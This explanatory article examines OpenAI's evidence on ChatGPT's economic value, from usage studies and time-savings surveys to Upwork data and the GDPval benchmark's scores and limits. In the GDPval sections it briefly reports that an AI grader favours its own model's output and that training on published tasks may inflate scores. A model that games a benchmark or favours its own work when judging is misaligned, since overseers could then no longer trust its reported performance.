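### Does ChatGPT create value through "decision support"?

Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT "provides economic value through decision support", especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. Their best evidence comes from matching messages to O*NET's work activities. About eight in ten work messages involve either handling information or making decisions and solving problems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. "Making decisions and solving problems" ranked first or second in every occupational group with enough data to compare.

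David Deming, a co-author, found this uniformity striking. Educators used ChatGPT most for documenting information, not teaching, and salespeople used it most for making decisions, not selling. In an article from Harvard (2025), he described people's use of ChatGPT as "so general that it applies to every job". He may be right, but O*NET's broadest categories could also be too vague to show differences between jobs.

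OpenAI took the high share of "asking" messages as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor, but that share covers all messages, including personal ones. At work, people more often want ChatGPT to produce something than to advise them. Among work messages, 56% are "doing", as UNU reports, and about 35% are requests for written output.

The larger problem is that the data contain requests but not results. If a shop owner asks whether to raise prices, the researchers can count the question, but they don't know whether she followed the advice or whether it was good. OpenAI described asking as "highly rated", but part of the evidence is a model's estimate of whether users were satisfied, and human labelers barely agreed on that.

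Users come back and send more messages over time, which is reasonable evidence that they find ChatGPT valuable. It doesn't show that they are more productive, and it shows even less about whether ChatGPT displaces workers. For example, a request to translate a contract takes work from a translator only if the user would otherwise have hired one, but the request looks the same if the user would have struggled through the contract alone or left it untranslated.

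### OpenAI's figures for time saved

OpenAI bases its direct claims about productivity on other evidence. Its July 2025 note mostly collected results from elsewhere, including a survey in which US teachers reported saving nearly six hours a week and a pilot in which Pennsylvania state employees reported saving 95 minutes a day. For its December 2025 enterprise report, OpenAI surveyed about 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, who said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. That would be a large effect, 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day, if it is real.

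These are workers' own estimates, and workers can be badly wrong about their own speed. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The tools have improved greatly since, but people may not have become better at estimating how long their work would take without them. OpenAI's economists had already raised the general problem in September 2025, when Chatterji and colleagues cited likely bias in self-reports as a weakness of earlier surveys of AI use.

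The December survey also covered companies that had chosen to buy the product, and probably overrepresents those where it worked well. Even an accurate figure for time saved would not show how employees used that time. An employee who saves 50 minutes may serve another customer, check the work more carefully or go home early, and an employer may eventually decide that it needs fewer employees.

Still, the enterprise report covered an increasingly important group that the consumer study had left out. In December 2026, OpenAI reported that business users were sending three times as many requests to its large reasoning models as seven months earlier.

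### Tasks from other occupations

In 2026 OpenAI's economists began to study whether AI changes who does a task. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 work messages from US users in eight occupational groups, including engineering, sales and law. They took each user's occupation from the role given at sign-up for ChatGPT Business. They used a model to match each message to an O*NET work activity, then checked whether that activity traditionally belonged to the user's occupation.

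Most messages (61.5%) were about generic tasks, such as writing an email. Another 21.8% were about tasks from the user's own occupation, and 16.8% were about tasks from another occupation. The report's higher figure, 43.5%, is the share of occupation-specific messages that were about another occupation (16.8 / 38.6). This share ranged from 28% to 77% across the eight groups and was highest among customer service staff. Messages about another occupation most often involved marketing and engineering tasks.

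Some of the work counted as cross-occupation is a normal part of the user's own job. For example, the report classifies one recurring task, discussing goods or services with customers, as customer service, but telling customers about products is also a normal part of marketing. This task makes up 70.8% of the customer-service work that marketers bring to ChatGPT. The share of cross-occupation messages also depends on how the researchers define them. It is no more than 30% for any group under the main method, but 35.2% for designers under another method used later in the report.

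Chin and Richmond write that their evidence suggests the list of tasks in a job "is changing". The data can't establish this because they don't include a comparison with the time before ChatGPT. Salespeople may always have done some of their own data analysis. They may also ask for help mainly with the tasks they know least well, in which case unfamiliar work would make up a larger share of their messages than of their jobs. Chin and Richmond caution that their results are not estimates of which occupations will gain or lose jobs.

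OpenAI's September follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), tracked users over time. The Chinese news agency 财联社's *OpenAI最新研究* (2026) reports that, among about 6,200 workers, cross-occupation tasks they had already tried rose from 13.1% of AI work activity in April to 25.9% in July. Part of this rise is probably automatic, since the list of tasks a person has tried can only get longer.

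Workers who used AI for a given cross-occupation task one month had a 23.6% chance of doing so again the next month, compared with 8.4% for similar workers who had not. People evidently return to some of these tasks, but it is unknown whether they took them over from a colleague or would have done them anyway.

### Freelancers on Upwork

Freelance markets are a good place to look for displacement because a client who no longer needs a translator can stop posting jobs without laying anyone off. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* series included a study of Upwork, a large online freelance marketplace, conducted with Upwork itself. It compares what people ask of ChatGPT with what clients hire freelancers to do. The researchers found shifting demand, new combinations of skills, and larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects.

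Other figures from the same marketplace show substantial losses. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. It also cites the data firm Vollna, which found that job posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

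AI can't be the only cause of those declines, since raw counts also reflect the state of the economy and competition from other platforms. A working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA suggests a smaller effect. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026 and found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. Education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. Experienced freelancers can therefore lose some of their advantage even where clients keep hiring.

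虎嗅网 reports that the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in a year, while average earnings per contract fell 13%. This fall does not necessarily contradict the larger budgets in the OpenAI study, since the two figures cover different projects and may use different comparisons. Even if budgets for AI-related projects grow, freelancers could have less work overall, and a writer who used to live on $200 assignments benefits only if she can win one of the larger projects.

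### What outsiders can check

In 2026 OpenAI turned the one-time study into a regular data release called Signals. The version of October 26, 2026 covers July 2024 to September 2026, and Chatterji and colleagues let anyone download, use and adapt it with attribution. It came with data on the share of messages for 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) describes. Economists can now compare, for example, the growth of programming requests in a country with programmer hiring there.

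OpenAI adds random noise to the totals in Signals so that nobody can use them to learn about a particular message, and figures for small groups are less precise. The first release randomly sampled 100,000 messages a month from all messages instead of one per conversation, so its shares differ somewhat from the 2025 paper's and the two series should not be joined. Signals also leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* page, it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

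Researchers outside OpenAI can also apply its categories to other conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used its published instructions to classify Australian conversations from WildChat. Another 2026 paper, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use dominated in all four countries, as OpenAI had found, and coursework was about as common as work. But "expressing" made up roughly a fifth of conversations, nearly double its share in OpenAI's 2025 sample. The populations and periods differ, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong, but it does suggest that the global averages hide large differences between countries.

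Chatterji and colleagues offer their analysis code on request, so other economists can inspect the calculations but not the labels. To study displacement, economists would also need data on the same users' later jobs and earnings.

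## How model output compares with professionals' work (GDPval, 2025)

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test finished work. Exposure scores are untested judgments, and ChatGPT messages show only what people asked for. In GDPval, a model and an experienced professional do the same task, and other professionals from that occupation compare the results without knowing which is which. The win-or-tie rate is the percentage of comparisons in which they judge the model's work as good as or better than the professional's.

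OpenAI's evaluation researchers built the test and described it in *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues. They thank Chatterji and Cunningham, among many others, for discussion, assistance and review, but Chatterji is not an author.

### How OpenAI chose the occupations and tasks

GDPval is named after gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, government, finance and health care. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay. They used GPT-4o to classify each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or non-digital. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. This produced 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

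The list includes software developers, lawyers, registered nurses, pharmacists and concierges. OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), describes the 60% rule differently, as a test of whether tasks involve physical or manual work. That standard is looser, because a task such as calming a patient's family is not manual but is not digital either. GDPval tests only nursing work that produces a file, such as a care plan, and leaves out patient care, so a high score is evidence only about nurses' paperwork.

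Professionals based the tasks on work from their own careers. They needed at least four years in the occupation and had 14 on average. OpenAI accepted about a tenth of applicants and paid at least $40 an hour. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Every task had at least three reviewers and an average of five. One reviewer from the same occupation checked that another professional in the field could complete the task with the material supplied. This check makes the comparison fair but excludes work that depends on knowing a particular workplace.

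The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the paper's results come from those 220 tasks. The median public task takes a professional five hours. The mean is 9.5 hours, because a few tasks take far longer.

Patwardhan and colleagues write that GDPval covers most of O*NET's work activities for these occupations. The public set covers 26 of the 41 activities, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific O*NET tasks (14%).

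### A task from the public set

The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reproduces one task for audio and video technicians. A touring band's technician has to draw a one-page stage plot, a diagram that shows the staff at each venue where to put the band's equipment.

The request describes what five musicians need. The two main singers use in-ear monitors but also want their vocals in the speakers in front of them. The drummer also sings and needs a speaker diagonally in front, at about ten o'clock. The bass player also brings an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each needing its own connection box. The plot must show the front of the stage at the bottom of the page, list the numbered inputs and outputs at the top, and number the floor speakers counterclockwise from stage right.

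This task is realistic and has many details to get wrong, but someone has already talked to the musicians, settled what each one wants and written it down. The request even includes an instruction to leave out extra drum microphones because the venues' staff will handle them.

### The first results

Patwardhan and colleagues tested seven models. They ran each model three times on every public task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model (220 tasks × 3 runs × 3 graders). Each comparison took over an hour on average. The files had no labels, but graders could sometimes guess their origin because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

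Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. The 2025 version of *GDPVAL*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, called this "just over half" of the tasks. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, corrected it to "just under half".

The paper also gives the share of comparisons that each OpenAI model won outright: 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. OpenAI stated in one part of its announcement that performance had more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and in another that it had more than tripled. The shares of outright wins are consistent with the second claim (39.0 / 12.5 = 3.1).

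OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a test on which a competitor's model scored highest. The result still suited the company's broader message, because it showed that AI models in general were getting close to professional quality.

Claude's lead depended heavily on the type of file. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and 46% on PDFs, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute Claude's strength to layout and visual style. Different occupations produce different kinds of files, so these figures don't isolate the effect of appearance, but a model can evidently gain a lot on GDPval by making better-looking documents. The researchers also used the ordinary chat interfaces for Claude, Gemini and Grok, while they gave OpenAI's models web search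 and a tool for running code.

### Why models lost, and how badly

Models most often lost because they failed to follow the instructions fully. Graders noted missing required content in 3.8% of Claude's results, 5.4% of GPT-5's, and 8.2% of both Gemini's and Grok's. They noted factual errors in 2% to 3.5% of each model's results, and broken formatting in 5.1% of GPT-5's and 2.6% of Claude's. A longer prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files as images, combined with picking the best of four attempts, raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

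The researchers then asked other experts how bad GPT-5's losing work was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that an employer could have used the work. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were catastrophic, for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, these catastrophic failures made up at most just under 2% of all its work, or about one deliverable in 55. That rate may be tolerable for slide decks, but it would not be for pharmacy work. The experts reviewed only losing work, so they could not find dangerous errors in documents that graders had preferred.

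In another 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first and thought GPT-5's work was better. Any two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, compared with a little over 50% for random grading. Because professionals often disagree about quality, a gap of a few points between two models means less than it would on a test with right answers.

OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the rate at which experts agreed with each other. However, the grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed with experts less often about the work of OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that models tend to favor their own output, and they do not treat the grader as a full substitute for human graders.

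### Scores since 2025

The win-or-tie rates of OpenAI's models rose quickly. GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025, a figure Arora (2025) discusses in *GDPVAL*. In April 2026, OpenAI reported 84.9% for its new GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

After that, GDPval became less prominent in OpenAI's launches. In July, OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026) replaced the win-or-tie rate with a rating from Artificial Analysis that placed GPT-5.6 Sol slightly behind Claude Fable 5 (1,748 to 1,760). In September, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) noted that the launch materials did not mention GDPval. TechRepublic found this odd because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "most economically valuable work".

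OpenAI may have preferred tests that made its model look better, or the reason may simply be that a model that already wins or ties 85% of comparisons has little room left to improve. Artificial Analysis has also dropped its version of GDPval from its main index.

The latest scores come from that version, GDPval-AA, which ranks models by Elo rating, a system developed for chess. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied.

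Artificial Analysis has models do the 220 public tasks, then asks one of three AI judges, made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to choose between two models' work. The resulting ratings therefore don't show how often a model beats a professional. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article, the June 2026 version of the scale put professionals' work at about 1,000. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower, at 962, but in OpenAI's April table Gemini 3.1 Pro won or tied two-thirds of its comparisons with professionals. Counting ties as successes explains part of this gap, and the two tests gave the models different tools. Even so, whether a given model "beats professionals" can depend on who runs the comparison. Artificial Analysis has since tied the scale to a DeepSeek model, so the current score of 1,866 can't be compared with the professionals' 1,000.

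### Why "100 times faster" is not what an employer saves

OpenAI said in its announcement that the best models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It added that these figures cover only the model's running time and fees, not the human work of checking, correcting and using the result.

Reviewing the model's attempts and redoing the unusable ones takes up most of the time a model could save. Suppose a professional needs 400 minutes for a task, reviewing a model's attempt takes 100 minutes, and 40% of attempts are usable. The professional always spends 100 minutes on the review and, 60% of the time, must then do the whole task. The expected time is 100 + 0.6 × 400 = 340 minutes, so the work goes about 1.2 times as fast.

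Patwardhan and colleagues did this calculation with measured values. The professionals estimated that they took 404 minutes per task on average, and reviews took 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of comparisons, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes. The speed-up is 404 / 360 = 1.12, compared with 90 when only the model's running time is counted. By the same method, the cost per task falls from $361 to about $307.

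| Model | Outright wins | Speed-up, model's running time only | Speed-up with one attempt, then redo by hand | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A figure below 1 means that using the model wastes time. With these review times, a model has to produce usable work in about 28% of attempts to break even, and GPT-4o's rate was well below that. The last column assumes that the professional keeps asking until the model succeeds and that every attempt has the same chance of success. This assumption is too optimistic if the model can't do the task and too pessimistic if the professional improves the request each time.

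The calculation also understates the saving by treating all losing work as useless, even though experts thought much of GPT-5's losing work was acceptable. But it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the saving.

Better models save more time, but the time needed for review limits the gain. Putting GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% into the same formula, with GPT-5's running time, gives a speed-up of about 2.3. Even if every attempt were usable, the speed-up would be only about 3.6, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes checking the work. The speed-up could get close to 100 only if the employer stopped checking.

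The speed advantage has also shrunk, perhaps because newer models spend longer on each task. OpenAI, quoted in Briefly's article on GPT-5.2, advertised the model as working at more than 11 times the speed of professionals for under 1% of the cost. The smaller speed advantage matters little to a professional who can do something else while the model works.

### From winning comparisons to doing jobs

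Chatterji told TechCrunch that people in these occupations can now "offload some of their work" to the models and do higher-value things, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. GDPval supports the first claim, at least for tasks like those it contains, but it has no data on how people use the time they save.

Its tasks also leave out much of what makes a job difficult. Experts rated 89% of the requests as well specified, but at work people often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

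The model also gets only one attempt, with no chance to revise after a client's feedback. GDPval excludes tasks that require communication between people, extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data or a company's own software. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach. GDPval would test only the work that follows that decision. Models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer.

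The ICLR version of GDPval describes the tasks more precisely. The 2025 abstract called them "real-world economically valuable tasks", and the later one calls them "real-world economically valuable digital knowledge-work tasks". The list of limitations now opens with the focus on self-contained computer work, though the title keeps the broader wording. The new version also warns that people could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement, and states that the findings are not meant to justify hiring or firing anyone.

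How AI compares with professionals depends heavily on which work is tested. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, a month after OpenAI reported 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 on GDPval.

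Both tests measure whether the model's work is at least as good as a person's, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. The Index uses whole projects, which are generally longer than GDPval's tasks and include architecture, game development and video animation. GDPval's results suggest that both the length and the type of work would lower a model's score, since win rates fell on longer tasks and varied widely by file type.

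In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% on the Index for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The earlier 2.5% is now much weaker evidence that models can't handle whole projects, although the best model still falls short on most of them.

The Index also separates the strongest models better than GDPval does. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 21% on the Index, half of Fable 5.2's score. On GDPval-AA, Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2 (1,866 to 1,830), but their margins of error overlap.

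### What outsiders can reproduce

Outsiders can check more of GDPval than of the ChatGPT study. Anyone can download the 220 public tasks with their reference files, run a model on them and judge the results. Arora did this on a small scale in 2025, comparing the output of several models on sample tasks. Artificial Analysis does it for the whole public set and publishes its prompts, its list of judges and the software that runs the models.

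Repeating the comparison with professionals is much harder. At OpenAI's minimum rate of $40 an hour and one hour per comparison, 1,980 separate comparisons would cost about $79,000 per model, and the real cost would be higher. Most outsiders therefore rely on AI judges or on OpenAI's figures. The research group Epoch AI, for example, takes its GDPval scores from the public leaderboard, so its charts are not an independent check. The other 1,100 tasks remain private.

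Developers can train their models on the published tasks or on similar work. OpenAI reported in the original announcement that it had successfully trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval. Some of the later rise in win-or-tie rates may therefore reflect practice at this kind of task rather than a general improvement at office work. OpenAI could check this by having experts grade new models' work on the private tasks, if it has kept those tasks out of training.
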